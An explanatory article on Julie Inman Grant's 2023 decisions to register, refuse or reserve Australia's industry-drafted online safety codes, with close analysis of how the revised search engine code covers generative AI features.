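# Julie Inman Grant's 2023 decisions on Australia's draft online safety codes and generative AI

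## How does an industry-drafted safety code become law in Australia?

Australia regulates some of the worst material on the internet through codes that the technology industry drafts for itself. Trade associations propose a code, which becomes enforceable against every company in the relevant part of the industry once the eSafety Commissioner, a government official, places it on a public register. On 31 May 2023 the Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, accepted five of eight proposed codes, refused two, and postponed her decision on the search engine code because it did not deal with generative AI, which is software that produces new text and images on request.

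Inman Grant has led eSafety, the national online safety regulator, since January 2017, after working for Microsoft, Twitter and Adobe. According to Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*, she was marking ten years in the role by November 2026. McConvey (2026) had already described her as the outgoing Commissioner in *Australia could make eSafety a committee to handle enforcement*.

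### From notice to register

The scheme comes from the Online Safety Act 2021 (Parliament of Australia, 2021), which divides the online industry into eight sections: social media, search engines, app stores, hosting companies, internet service providers, makers and suppliers of equipment, "relevant electronic services" and "designated internet services". Relevant electronic services are those people use to communicate, such as email, messaging, dating services and online games. Designated internet services include most other websites and apps, along with online file and photo storage.

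Each section of the industry is meant to have its own rules. According to eSafety, the Commissioner has to ask industry for a draft before she can write them herself. She sends a written notice to associations that represent the section, listing what the code should cover and giving them at least 120 days. The associations publish a draft, take comments from the public and from companies in the section for at least 30 days, and send her the result. She can register it or refuse, but section 140 of the Act, which governs registration, gives her no power to rewrite it. If the draft is inadequate, in practice she has to tell the associations what is wrong and wait for a better one.

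If a draft code lacks adequate safeguards, or Inman Grant refuses to register it, she may write an industry standard herself, after publishing a draft of the standard for at least 30 days of comment. A standard overrides any code that conflicts with it. This gives her leverage, because the associations draft their codes knowing that she may write the rules instead. In her letter on the search engine draft, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code*, Inman Grant (2023) told them that she intended to write a standard for any section whose code she did not register.

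Parliament's stated intention was to have a registered code for each section within six months of the scheme's start, or a standard within twelve. The Act took effect on 23 January 2022, so both dates had passed before Inman Grant gave her first formal views on the drafts. The delay had no legal consequence, because the Act only calls for the Commissioner to make reasonable efforts to meet the timetable.

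### The section 140 test

Before she can register a code, the Commissioner must be satisfied of several things:

- The association represents the section of the industry in question.
- The code applies to the companies in that section and deals with their online activities.
- The code provides "appropriate community safeguards" for each matter of substantial relevance to the community, and handles any lesser matter in an appropriate manner.
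- The association published a draft, invited comments from the public and from the industry, and considered what came in.

The association must also have consulted Inman Grant during the drafting. A draft must meet all the conditions, and in her letters she took the view that she has no power to register one that fails any of them. If a draft meets them all, the Act provides that she "may" register it, but does not require her to.

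Nearly all of the argument in 2023 was about safeguards. Section 140 does not list which measures count as appropriate and leaves that judgement to the Commissioner, so the best guide to its meaning is how she applied it. Her notices to the associations set out numbered matters, each framed as an objective. Matter 1, for example, was that companies should have effective systems, workable at scale, for taking reasonable and proactive steps against the most serious material. For each matter, she assessed whether the draft's proposed measures would work, whether she could enforce them, and how they compared with what companies were already doing.

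The industry associations had argued that file and photo storage services should not have to scan for illegal material, because of users' privacy. Inman Grant disagreed in eSafety's letter on designated internet services, *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023). She pointed to hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of images already identified and verified as abuse. More than 200 organisations used PhotoDNA, a hash-matching tool, and some popular cloud storage services already ran automated detection with human review. She concluded that it was reasonable to require the same of storage services generally.

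The Commissioner therefore reasons from what some firms do to what all of them can fairly be asked to do. This makes the test practical, but the safeguards a Commissioner can call appropriate change with the technology. A draft that looked nearly good enough in February may look incomplete by May, even if the law has not changed.

### The material the codes cover

The Act divides material into two broad classes. The law firm Bird & Bird summarises Class 1 as material that would be refused classification, the category Australia's film and publications censors use for content that nobody may legally sell or show. Class 2 is mostly adult content such as pornography, and the associations left it for a later round of codes.

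For the first round of codes, eSafety and the industry divided the material more finely. Class 1A covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence. Class 1B covers other crime and violence material and drug-related material. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2023) lists all five kinds as the subject of the codes, but Inman Grant's demands differed between them. On storage services, she demanded technology to detect child abuse and terrorist material. For class 1B, she mostly wanted companies to promise to enforce their own policies, because she had noticed that a company could comply with the draft by publishing a policy and then ignoring it.

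Class 1 already covered synthetic images, because classification depends on what a picture shows, not how it was made. For child abuse material, the classification rules extend to depictions of a person who merely appears to be under 18, so the image need not show a real child. An AI-generated picture of this kind was therefore class 1A material in 2022, just as a photograph was, and Parliament did not have to amend the law. The duties in each code determine who has to do what about such a picture, and a duty written for a company that links to other people's pages may fit badly when the company's own software can produce the picture.

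### Enforcement and penalties

Registration gives a code legal force, but a company that breaches the code is liable to a civil penalty only if it then disobeys the Commissioner's written direction to comply. Breaching a standard carries a penalty without any such direction, so an association that holds out for a weak code risks getting a standard that is easier to enforce.

eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* lists the Commissioner's options as directions to comply, formal warnings, infringement notices, enforceable undertakings, and applications to a court for an injunction or a civil penalty. After two or more contraventions in twelve months, she can also ask the Federal Court to order a service to shut down if its continued operation poses a significant risk to community safety. This power covers social media, relevant electronic services, designated internet services and internet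 providers, but not search engines.

The money has changed enormously. In 2023 the maximum was 500 penalty units, a penalty unit being the standard amount from which Australian federal law calculates fines. Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026) gives the unit's value as $275 in the first half of 2023. That works out at $137,500 for an individual and, because courts can fine a company five times as much, $687,500 for a company. For a firm the size of Google this was close to nothing. (The figure of up to $700,000 a day in some press reports from February 2023 concerned a different power, under which eSafety can order companies to answer questions about their safety measures.)

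By December 2024, Parliament had raised the maximum penalty for both codes and standards to 30,000 penalty units (Parliament of Australia, *Online Safety Act 2021*, 2021, December 2024 compilation). The industry's 2025 statement, *Australia's digital industry associations welcome registration of remaining Online Safety Codes*, put the top fine at $49.5 million, which is correct for the unit value at the time. At the unit value in force since July 2026, $364, the same calculation gives $54.6 million, about eighty times the maximum when Inman Grant made her decisions.

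| | May 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty units | 500 | 30,000 |
| Value of one unit | $275 | $364 |
| Maximum for an individual | $137,500 | $10.92 million |
| Maximum for a company | $687,500 | $54.6 million |

The larger figure may not last long, because the whole scheme is set to be replaced. On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care law, with penalties of up to 5% of a technology company's global revenue (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law*, 2026). Mallesons (2026), a law firm writing about the draft bill, expected the new regime to replace the existing codes and standards. In the September exposure draft (Department of Infrastructure, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, 2026), the repeal takes effect twelve months after Royal Assent. On that timetable the codes would stay enforceable until about the end of 2027.

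### The drafts and the February letters

Inman Grant issued her notices on 11 April 2022 and asked for codes by 9 September. In June she extended the deadline to 18 November. Six associations formed a steering group to do the work:

- Communications Alliance, for telecommunications companies
- Digital Industry Group Inc, known as DIGI, for the large online platforms
- BSA | The Software Alliance
- the Australian Mobile Telecommunications Association
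- the Consumer Electronics Suppliers' Association
- the Interactive Games & Entertainment Association

The six industry associations opened their drafts to public comment on 1 September 2022. On 18 November, the deadline, they submitted eight codes and a set of "head terms" that applied to all of them. All six associations were jointly responsible for designated internet services, while Communications Alliance and DIGI were responsible for search.

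On 9 February 2023 Inman Grant wrote back with her preliminary views, and none of the eight drafts satisfied her. She said she had not yet decided, and invited the associations to respond or submit amended drafts by 9 March. InnovationAus' *Industry releases draft online safety codes, reveals eSafety concerns* overstated this by reporting that she had "rejected" the drafts. Her criticism was extensive, though, and InnovationAus counted eight matters on which she faulted the equipment code and five for designated internet services. The associations released the drafts and the letters later that month, after Greens senator David Shoebridge complained publicly about the secrecy.

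Search got off lightly, with only two matters at issue. Her objections were these.

The draft code required search companies to keep investing in technology to improve their algorithms. But a company could comply just by publishing information about how it indexed web pages and regularly testing its algorithms' performance. Inman Grant observed that a company could learn from the tests that its rankings were surfacing class 1A material and do nothing about it.

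A company would have six months to answer a request for a compliance report, and no report could fall due until eighteen months after registration. By then the data would be at least six months old. Inman Grant suggested a two-month limit. She also wanted the reports to include more detail, such as the number of complaints a company had received and how it had spent money on safety.

The draft covered services provided to "Australian end-users", which the head terms defined by residence, while the Act refers to end-users in Australia. Read literally, the draft left out a tourist searching from a hotel in Sydney. On Inman Grant's reading, this gap was enough by itself to prevent registration.

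**Enforceability.** The head terms excused companies from doing anything that would break another law. Inman Grant thought such a blanket exclusion was undesirable and wanted companies to raise specific conflicts with her as they arose.

Inman Grant's complaints suggest that she accepted the code's basic design and wanted the drafting tightened. Three fairly modest amendments would have resolved most of them, though she warned that amending the code would not guarantee its registration. Her letter did not mention generative AI. Both the letter and the draft code dealt with search engines that crawl, index and rank pages written by other people.

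The timing explains much of this. The associations submitted their draft twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 6 February 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, and said it would add AI features to its search engine. Microsoft unveiled a version of Bing with a built-in chatbot the next day. Inman Grant's letter went out two days later, but her staff had very likely finished most of it before these announcements.

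The industry asked for more time, and Inman Grant moved the deadline from 9 to 31 March. She said in eSafety's *Online industry given more time to resubmit draft codes* that her office had been raising similar concerns for the past nine to twelve months. That was true of the concerns in her letters, but it could hardly have been true of AI in search. The associations resubmitted all eight codes on 31 March, several weeks after the public began using Microsoft's chatbot. On 10 May, while she was still considering the codes, Google announced that it would begin putting AI-written answers at the top of its search results.

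## What did Inman Grant decide in June 2023, and on what grounds?

Inman Grant made her decisions on 31 May 2023, two months after the associations resubmitted the codes, and announced them the next day.

| Draft code | Decision | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Social media, app stores, hosting, internet service providers, equipment | Accepted | Registration on 16 June, in force six months later |
| Designated internet services, relevant electronic services | Refused | Inman Grant writes a standard for each |
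| Search engines | Reserved | The associations revise the code within four weeks |

She refused the two codes because she thought they failed the section 140 test of appropriate community safeguards. Her main objection to both was that they did not require important services to look for known abuse and terrorist material. She held back the search code because of generative AI, which was not a ground for either refusal.

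iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content* reported at the time that she had "reserved judgement" on the search code, which is not the same as refusing it. The difference matters in law, because a refusal would have allowed Inman Grant to write a standard for search engines herself. By reserving her decision she left the drafting with the industry. The grounds are easy to mix up too, because in October 2023 she wrote that the standards replacing the two refused codes would also include protections against generative AI. That was a plan for the new rules. It had not been her objection to the old ones.

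In her announcement, Inman Grant commended the industry for significant amendments since February and said the need for action was growing. She said reports to her office of child sexual exploitation and abuse material had risen 285% in the first quarter of 2023 compared with a year earlier. That figure looks too high. The news site Crikey gave the counts as 8,894 reports against 3,701, an increase of 140%. Another Crikey article called the rise "nearly threefold", whereas a 285% increase would be nearly fourfold. Someone may have turned "285% of last year's figure" into "an increase of 285%". Reports had clearly risen a lot, but a count of reports does not show which kinds of service held the material, which was the point she and the industry disagreed on.

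### File and photo storage

The draft code for designated internet services had to cover everything from grocery websites to iCloud, so the associations sorted services by the risk that people would use them to find, share or store class 1A and 1B material. Tier 1 was for higher-risk services, Tier 2 for moderate risk and Tier 3 for the lowest. Most companies would assess their own risk, but the code assigned some types of service to a tier. It put pornography and "gore" sites in Tier 1. It put news sites, film and game services, shops and web browsers in Tier 3, where they had no duties unless they added a significant new feature that raised their risk.

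Only Tier 1 services had to look for known child abuse material. The tiers sensibly placed the heaviest duty where the danger was greatest, and the eSafety Commissioner's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) for the refusal accepted them in principle. But the tiers did not apply to file and photo storage. The associations reasoned that all storage services had similar risks and gave them a separate list of duties, which did not include detection. Google Drive and OneDrive would therefore not have had to check for known abuse images, although a pornography site would.

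This omission was decisive for eSafety because offenders use storage to keep and pass on the material. People distribute it from private folders by sharing the account login. eSafety also cited research by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, which showed that offenders used image hosts and online storage sites more than any other type of website. The draft exempted both private phone backups and sites where anyone with a link can open a picture, though the research is better evidence about the latter.

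The associations had told eSafety that they could not agree to a detection duty "due to privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied, as it had in February, that companies could use hash matching, which does not require anyone at the company to look through a customer's photographs. Specialist organisations that may lawfully view the material verify the images on the lists used for matching. eSafety also argued that smaller firms had options.

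The industry also worried about mistakes. The draft code included a warning that "hash lists are not infallible", and a wrong match can lead a company to report an innocent person for possessing child abuse material. eSafety later cited a false positive rate of one in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, from the computer scientist Hany Farid's testimony to the US Congress. That rate is reassuring about the software, but it doesn't account for pictures added to the list by mistake, which were closer to the industry's point.

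Crikey raised a better-known case, in which Google flagged a father over medical photographs of his child and locked him out of his account. But a newly taken photograph cannot be on a list of known images, so this is an argument against software that tries to recognise *new* abuse material. eSafety had the stronger argument on known child abuse images, since large companies were already scanning for them voluntarily. Terrorist material is harder to judge, because a journalist or researcher may have a good reason to keep footage of a mass shooting, and a matching fingerprint cannot show why someone has the file.

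eSafety had two further objections to the storage rules. Tier 1 services had to invest in ways to disrupt and deter abuse and terrorist material, including new material that nobody had yet verified, and storage services did not. Here eSafety was asking for investment rather than immediate deployment, and it conceded that in many cases nobody had yet tested such tools effectively at scale.

The other objection was that a storage service did not have to enforce its own rules against illegal material if it considered itself incapable of reviewing its customers' files. The journalist Brandon How reported at the time, in *Industry makes last attempt at online safety codes*, that the associations had added this idea of capability in March. The associations gave end-to-end encryption as an example. eSafety feared that companies would judge their capability by their existing system and never consider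 redesigning it. Even a company that cannot open a file can investigate a complaint or send the customer a warning.

eSafety mentioned AI-generated material only once in these reasons, when it listed "deepfake content" among the emerging risks that investment in detecting new material might help with. The associations would have met the objections in the document, without addressing generative AI, if they had required storage services to detect and remove known abuse and terrorist material, to invest in disrupting and deterring such material, whether known or new, and to enforce their own policies.

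### Email, messaging and encryption

Inman Grant refused the relevant electronic services code for the same lack of appropriate safeguards, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) for the standard that replaced it. eSafety published a summary of reasons for this refusal too. In her announcement, Inman Grant said more specifically that the draft did not require email services, or "some partially encrypted messaging services", to detect and flag known child abuse material.

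Inman Grant had first made the argument in her February letter. The November draft required only very large, high-risk services to detect known abuse images. She wanted that duty extended to all high-risk services, to encrypted services and to "closed communication" services, where a user needs someone's contact details to reach them (email is the main example). She accepted that encryption and phone networks limited what some companies could do, so she asked for "systems, processes and/or technologies" rather than any particular tool. She also pointed out that Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Match Group had endorsed voluntary principles on child abuse material since 2020, and that the draft's requirements fell short of those principles.

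Her case was easier to make for email than for "partially encrypted" services. Most email providers can technically read what passes through their servers, and eSafety noted that some already used hash matching. She did not define "partially encrypted" in the announcement. The term most naturally describes services that encrypt messages on the way to the company's servers but can read them there, or that offer end-to-end encryption only as an option. In either case the company can see at least some of the content, which fits her remark that these services could take proactive steps.

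With full end-to-end encryption, however, the company's servers hold only scrambled data, which cannot be compared with a list. Under the associations' head terms, which applied to all eight codes, no company had to build a systemic weakness into an encrypted service, create a new ability to decrypt messages, make encryption less effective, or monitor private communications. The digital rights group Access Now quoted these terms in its *Submission on the Revised Draft Industry Codes, under the Online Safety Act* (2023). Notes in the messaging code added that certain duties did not require client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a file before encrypting it.

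The messaging code also treated encrypted services as a separate category. They did not have to detect known material, but they did have to invest in ways to disrupt and deter people from sharing it. Access Now thought even this went too far, because the code put no clear limit on what a company might have to build. eSafety objected instead to the exemption from detection. Its December fact sheet, *Draft Online Safety (Relevant Electronic Services)* (eSafety Commissioner, 2023), called this a "blanket exemption" and said eSafety had dropped it from the replacement because it was too broad. An encrypted service can still check the parts that are not encrypted, such as usernames and the messages that users report.

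It is less clear whether the exemption was itself a ground for refusal. Inman Grant did not mention fully encrypted services in her announcement. The fact sheet says the replacement addresses both the concerns in the May reasons and additional issues that eSafety identified, but it does not say which group the exemption belongs to. Her February letter makes it likely that she also objected to the exemption in May. The ground she gave publicly, however, concerned services that could already see the material but had no duty to look for it.

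### Search engines and generative AI

The search code covered only the material a search returned, not material the search engine itself could generate, according to Information Age's *New search engine rules to tackle AI and child abuse*. Inman Grant called it "not fit for purpose" now that companies were building generative AI into search. She warned of AI-generated deepfake child abuse material and terrorist and extremist propaganda, and gave the associations four weeks to submit a revised code.

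In The Policymaker's *Safeguarding the future* (October 2023), Inman Grant wrote that the announcements by Microsoft and Google had changed how she saw search engines and the content they could show people. This plausibly explains why a code that needed three modest amendments in February was unacceptable in May. A company that links to an illegal image can remove the link. If its own chatbot produces the image, there may be no link to remove, and the company has to prevent its software from making the image, which rules about ranking and indexing don't address.

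### Was it fair to raise AI so late?

The associations had some reason to feel unfairly treated. Inman Grant's February letter was supposed to tell them what was wrong with the search code, and it did not mention AI. They then did much of what she asked. How reported that all eight revised codes applied to anyone physically in Australia and gave companies two months, not six, to produce a compliance report, which were two of her three main requests on search. *Online safety tsar rejects two industry codes*, published by InnovationAus, also describes meetings in the days before the associations resubmitted, at which she took them through her "red line" issues. It mentions proactive detection as one of these and does not mention AI. The public had been using Microsoft's chatbot for weeks by then, so if eSafety already had doubts about AI in search, it should have raised them in March.

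In March 2024, when the revised search code took effect, Inman Grant defended her decision not to register the original in June 2023. She argued in the eSafety Commissioner's *Search engines will need to take steps to tackle child sexual abuse* that it "would have been out of date before it commenced". The dates support her, because if she had registered it with the other five codes on 16 June, it would have come into force in mid-December 2023, about ten months after Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing.

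Inman Grant could perhaps have registered the search engine code anyway and left AI to its first review. Ordinary search results would have come under enforceable rules about three months sooner, since the revised code started on 12 March 2024. But until the review, companies would have been adding AI to their search engines under a code that did not cover it. She also had no power to insert an AI clause herself, and the Act required her to be satisfied with the safeguards when she registered the code, regardless of what she had written in February.

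Google and Microsoft are both members of DIGI, one of the two associations responsible for the search code. They knew far more than eSafety about what they planned to build into their search engines, and the associations could have raised it themselves when they resubmitted the code on 31 March.

The complaint about process is reasonable but minor. eSafety probably could have raised the problem two months earlier. Once it had noticed the problem, asking for a redraft was better than registering a code that was already out of date for the products it covered, and much less severe than refusing it. The four weeks allowed for the redraft were tight, and the associations took about five.

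### Reactions in June

The industry's public response was mild. Communications Alliance (2023) welcomed the five acceptances and said it would work with eSafety on the search code. It did not object to the late request on AI. Christiane Gillespie-Jones, who led its work on the codes, said the two refused codes "would have also been worthy of registration" because they could have raised standards across a very wide range of companies. Her point about breadth is fair, but it does not address the complaint about storage and email.

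DIGI, which led the drafting with Communications Alliance, later described the drafting as an intense effort by more than 285 industry participants over 21 months. When eSafety approved the revised search code in September, a spokesperson said DIGI was pleased and that the industry had worked hard to reflect developments in generative AI, according to a wire report in Lincoln Daily News.

Child safety campaigners were happier about the refusals. Rys Farthing of Reset.Tech, part of a coalition that had opposed letting the industry write the codes, told InnovationAus that the decision showed a commitment to putting Australian children first. International Justice Mission, which works with police and child victims in the Philippines, said its cases there showed Australians and other foreigners using online storage to keep and share abuse material. Its statement, IJM Australia (2023), also criticised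 the exemption for encrypted services and argued that tools for detecting known material without compromising privacy were widely available. The statement's example was NeuralHash, Apple's system for matching images on a customer's own device. This was a poor choice, because Apple had dropped its plan for such scanning in 2022 after fierce criticism.

Digital rights groups saw the same decisions as a step towards mass surveillance. In *What are the RES DIS codes and why do they matter*, Electronic Frontiers Australia (EFA) warned of false positives and of governments later extending the scanning to other kinds of content. It wrote as if the new standards would certainly require companies to scan email, stored photographs and dating sites, although Inman Grant had not yet published a draft. It also complained that civil society had been given little say. The associations had held two rounds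 of public consultation and considered 88 submissions in the first, but they were consulting on their own codes, which protected encryption more than Inman Grant would accept. Groups like EFA would now have to make their case to her.

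## What does the redrafted search code require for AI-generated material?

The associations sent eSafety a revised search code on 6 July 2023 and, after feedback from eSafety, submitted another version on 14 August. According to eSafety's *Background to the Phase 1 industry codes*, Inman Grant decided on 7 September to register it. She announced the decision the next day and placed the code on the register on 12 September. It took effect on 12 March 2024.

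The associations rewrote the definitions so that most of a search company's ordinary duties also apply to its AI features, and they added a few duties that apply only to AI. They could have met her request with a single clause about AI.

The first measure in eSafety's *Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2023) covers search algorithms. Inman Grant had criticised the November 2022 draft for requiring little more than testing. As well as testing, the registered code requires appropriate steps to adjust the algorithms where tests show a need, to keep improving them, and to reduce the risks from AI-generated material.

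### What counts as a search result

The code defines "search results" as results "whether generated by artificial intelligence or otherwise". The definition includes links, thumbnails, and longer answers and summaries. A note adds that these can include images and video made by AI. A paragraph or picture that a search engine generates at the top of the page is therefore a search result in the same way as a link.

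The redrafted code's commitments about class 1 material apply to material that AI generates on the service, as the eSafety Commissioner concluded in her reasons for registering the code. This deals with the main defect of the earlier draft.

All search engines have the same duties regardless of size, except that those with more than 500,000 monthly users in Australia must also have procedures for sharing information with eSafety, police and other organisations to keep child sexual exploitation material out of results. If a site displays another company's results and has no control over the search technology, the company that controls the technology is responsible under the code, not the site.

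### Reviewing the risks

Clause 5 required each company to review its search engine's risks as soon as reasonably practical after the code took effect. The review had to focus on features added since 9 March 2023 that increased the risk of illegal material appearing in results. The company had to consider what its AI features were for, whether people could use them to generate illegal material, and what data it had used to train them. It then had to take appropriate steps to reduce the risks it found.

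The training data matters because a model that has learned from abusive images may be better at producing them. The code requires the company to take the data into account, but not to remove anything from it, publish the review or send the review to eSafety.

The 9 March starting date is odd because Microsoft had unveiled its Bing chatbot a month earlier, which put the chatbot outside the review's main focus. The date may come from Inman Grant's original deadline for the revised drafts. Leaving the chatbot out of the main focus probably made little practical difference, since Microsoft still had to consider its AI features generally, and the code's other measures apply to a feature regardless of when it was introduced.

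Measure 4 covers later features. Before launching one that significantly increases the risk of illegal material appearing in results, a company must carry out another review and take reasonable steps to reduce the added risk. The company makes the first judgement about whether the increase is significant, and it does not need eSafety's approval to launch. The code's list of things to consider, which includes training data, applies only to the opening review. A company reviewing a new image generator in 2026 would be wise to look at the training data, but measure 4 does not expressly require this.

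### Preventing illegal answers and images

Measure 1 covers all class 1A material. Besides testing and improving its systems, a company must take appropriate steps to deploy suitable safeguards, and the code gives four examples:

- tuning, which means further training to change how a model responds
- classifiers, which are programs that recognise and block prohibited material
- adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave
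- meta prompts, which are standing instructions that the company gives the model and the user does not normally see

The same measure requires companies to take appropriate steps to research technology that would help users identify deepfake images. Butler (2023) reported in the Guardian article *Australia* that Inman Grant expected the rules to make companies work on building such tools. The code requires only research, however, so a company could comply without ever giving its users a detector.

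Measure 2(b), the strictest provision on AI, requires a company to take appropriate steps to ensure that its AI features "do not return search results that contain CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). CSAM is a narrower category than child sexual exploitation material, the term used in the definition of class 1A. eSafety's guidance for companies, *Online Safety Codes and Standards* (2025), explains that abuse material shows a sexual assault against a child, while exploitation material also includes exploitative descriptions of children and instructions for paedophile activity.

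An AI-written guide to grooming a child could therefore fall outside measure 2(b), although measure 1 would still apply to it. Terrorist propaganda could also fall outside measure 2(b), even though Inman Grant gave terrorist groups' use of generative AI as a reason for covering the technology. She told the Guardian that this use was "already happening".

For class 1B material, such as instructions for making drugs, the duties are weaker still. Measure 5 requires companies to invest in improving their algorithms and to adopt appropriate safeguards against such material in AI answers, with the stated aim of limiting people's exposure to it. The accompanying non-binding guidance suggests ranking pages that encourage crime or drug use as "lowest quality" and using those rankings to keep the material out of AI summaries.

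| Material | Main duty for AI features in search |
|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse material | Take appropriate steps to ensure that AI features do not return it |
| Other class 1A material, including pro-terror material | Take appropriate steps to make it harder to find, through testing, adjustment and safeguards |
| Class 1B material | Invest in better algorithms and adopt appropriate safeguards to limit exposure |

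A lower standard for class 1B is defensible. Whether a description of drug use or violence is illegal can depend on its artistic, educational or medical purpose, so a crude filter would block much legitimate writing. The omission of pro-terror material from measure 2(b) is harder to defend. Such material is also difficult to filter without blocking news reporting and research, but there is little reason for a search engine's own AI to generate a terrorist manifesto.

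### Telling users and the regulator

Under measure 9, companies must make clear, where relevant, when a user is dealing with an AI feature. They must also explain how their AI features protect users from class 1 material. Users must be able to report illegal material in search results, including AI answers. But the separate process for requesting removal under measure 10 refers to "pages". That wording suits a link better than a picture the search engine has just made, because the picture may not be on any page.

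The code does not require companies to inform eSafety quickly about changes to their services. Measure 8 requires updates on significant changes, including improvements to AI models. If a new feature makes the service materially riskier, the company has 42 days to answer after eSafety asks about it in writing. Otherwise, the update can wait for the company's next compliance report. eSafety learned about AI in search from public announcements in February 2023, and under these rules it could easily learn about the next big change the same way.

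Measure 17 requires compliance reports, again only if eSafety asks for them. A report must describe what the company has done, explain why its measures are appropriate, and give the volume of child exploitation and pro-terror material it has flagged and dealt with. It must also give the number of complaints about breaches of the code. In February, Inman Grant had also asked for the number of complaints about how companies handled illegal material, but the final list does not include it.

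The associations cut the time for answering a request to two months, as Inman Grant had asked, but the final code still did not allow any report to be due in its first twelve months of operation. The earliest possible due date was 12 March 2025, eighteen months after registration, the delay she had objected to in February. She registered the code anyway, presumably because she thought the two-month limit was the more important change.

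### One image generator in two places

Suppose that in June 2024 a search company added an image generator to its results page, so that when a user typed a description, a picture appeared above the links. The company also offered the same generator as a separate app.

Before launching an AI image generator on its results page, a search company had to review the risks, since a tool that can draw anything makes illegal images more likely. It had to test the generator, try to trick it into producing class 1A material, and fix any problems it found. It needed safeguards against child sexual abuse images in particular. It also had to label the feature as AI, explain its protections, deal with users' reports, and answer eSafety's questions about the feature.

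None of those duties applied to the app. A note to clause 2 limits the code to features "integrated within the search functionality and the user interface" of a search engine, and leaves standalone tools to whichever other code or standard fits them best. No such code or standard was in force for the app in June 2024, because the rules for standalone AI tools did not start until 22 December 2024. The company might well have kept the same filters in both places anyway, to avoid maintaining two versions.

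The company would probably fail if it argued that the generator was not part of search even on the results page, because the code expressly treats AI-made images as a possible form of search result and eSafety reads it that way. The argument would rely on the code's description of a search engine as a service for searching an index of web pages, since a generator may make an image without using the index. The same note also makes it relevant whether a feature's purpose is to produce search results.

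If a button on the results page opened the generator on another website, the generator would be harder to classify. In its guidance, eSafety tells companies to consider whether a service has its own sign-up and terms, how people reach it, and how closely its functions are integrated with the other service's. A generator with its own address and login would look like a separate service, even if most people arrived from the search page.

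The boundary made sense for a code about search engines, but it meant that somebody who wanted to make illegal images could try another tool. When the code took effect, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Dudley-Nicholson that it "doesn't fix the problem" because there were many other ways to reach such tools, but that search was an obvious place to start (*Search engine rules to ban AI-generated abuse images*).

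### How much do "appropriate steps" require?

The phrase "appropriate steps" appears throughout the AI provisions, even in measure 2(b). So if a user tricks a search engine into producing an abusive image, the image alone does not prove a breach. eSafety would have to show that the company's precautions were inadequate, which is much harder than showing that the image exists because the company holds most of the evidence.

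Jennifer Duxbury of DIGI, who led the drafting, defended the flexible wording to Information Age, saying the codes were "principles based" and that flexibility would help them adapt as technology changed. Her argument has considerable merit. The four safeguards in measure 1 are only examples, so the associations do not have to amend the code whenever someone invents a better one. An absolute ban would also have put even a careful company in breach the first time anyone got past its filters, and no company could promise in 2023 that its model would never produce a prohibited image.

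The drawback is uncertainty, which Inman Grant had worried about in February, when she wrote that a code must be clear enough to enforce. The code helps her a little. For example, in the opening risk review, a company must take into account the need to demonstrate that its measures are reasonable. A company that had never tested its image generator, or had no classifier, would struggle to do that. But the more likely case is a company with ordinary safeguards that sometimes fail, and that company would be difficult to pursue.

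### The announcements and the text

eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections*, the announcement of September 2023, described the code fairly accurately. It said that search engines would have to take important steps to reduce the risk of returning abuse material, and to reduce the risk of people using AI in search to make synthetic versions. Press reports turned this into something firmer. Byron Kaye of Reuters reported that the code would require that AI functions "cannot produce" such material, and Dudley-Nicholson wrote in March 2024 that it would "ban" the use of search engines' AI tools to make it.

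Inman Grant overstated the code's effect when it came into force. In the eSafety Commissioner's announcement, she said it helped ensure that one of the key gateways to the material "is closed". The code is useful because it makes class 1A material harder to come across, but according to a note to measure 1, someone can still find a specific item by entering its web address or searching for its exact location.

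The reports of penalties were also misleading. Shorten wrote in *Google, Yahoo and Bing ordered to stop serving up child sexual exploitation* that companies faced fines of up to $782,000 a day if they failed to comply with the code. Inman Grant had mentioned penalties only for disobeying a direction to comply.

### Reactions to the redraft

Nobody directly involved objected in public. DIGI's spokesperson told Kaye that the associations had been "codifying best practices for industry", which suggests that much of the code described what leading companies were already doing or intended to do. Smaller search engines might still have had to improve, but Google, which already had its own safety staff and filters, had about 93% of the Australian market by Shorten's account.

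Michelle Rowland, then the Minister for Communications, welcomed the code and said it was good to see industry taking responsibility. Neither Google nor Microsoft seems to have commented separately. An early version of the Reuters story, which the South China Morning Post published as *Australia to order AI-created child sexual abuse content does not appear*, reported that the two companies were not immediately available for comment. Reuters also corrected its story to remove a statement that Microsoft belonged to DIGI. If Microsoft was not a member in September 2023, DIGI's welcome of the code cannot be taken as Microsoft's view.

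Inman Grant praised the companies for their work and called the code a great example of collaboration between regulators and industry. Her office later gave the industry less credit, writing in *Inquiry into the Internet Search Engine Services Online Safety Code* (2025), an eSafety submission to a Senate committee, that the early drafts had not covered AI and that the associations addressed it only after she raised it. Both accounts can be true, since the associations redrafted the code quickly once she asked.

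The submission also defended her late request on legal grounds. eSafety argued that Parliament wanted a code to deal with emerging harms as they stood when the Commissioner considered it. Section 140 does not state this explicitly, but it is a sensible interpretation.

### The code in 2025 and 2026

The code is still in force, and the associations do not appear to have amended it since 2023. eSafety's December 2025 guidance lists it with its original start date and includes separate advice for search engines with built-in AI. The code clearly covers AI summaries at the top of a results page, whichever model generates them.

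A second search code took effect on 27 December 2025 and covers lawful material unsuitable for children, such as pornography. eSafety said the code would require search engines to blur pornographic and extremely violent image results and direct people searching about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to support services.

Much less is publicly known about compliance with the 2023 code. eSafety has been entitled to receive compliance reports from search engines since March 2025, but measure 17 does not require companies to publish them. Dudley-Nicholson was therefore wrong to report that search engines would have to "publish annual reports", although the heading above the measure uses the same words. Without the reports, an outsider cannot tell how often AI features in search produce illegal material, or how often the safeguards stop it.

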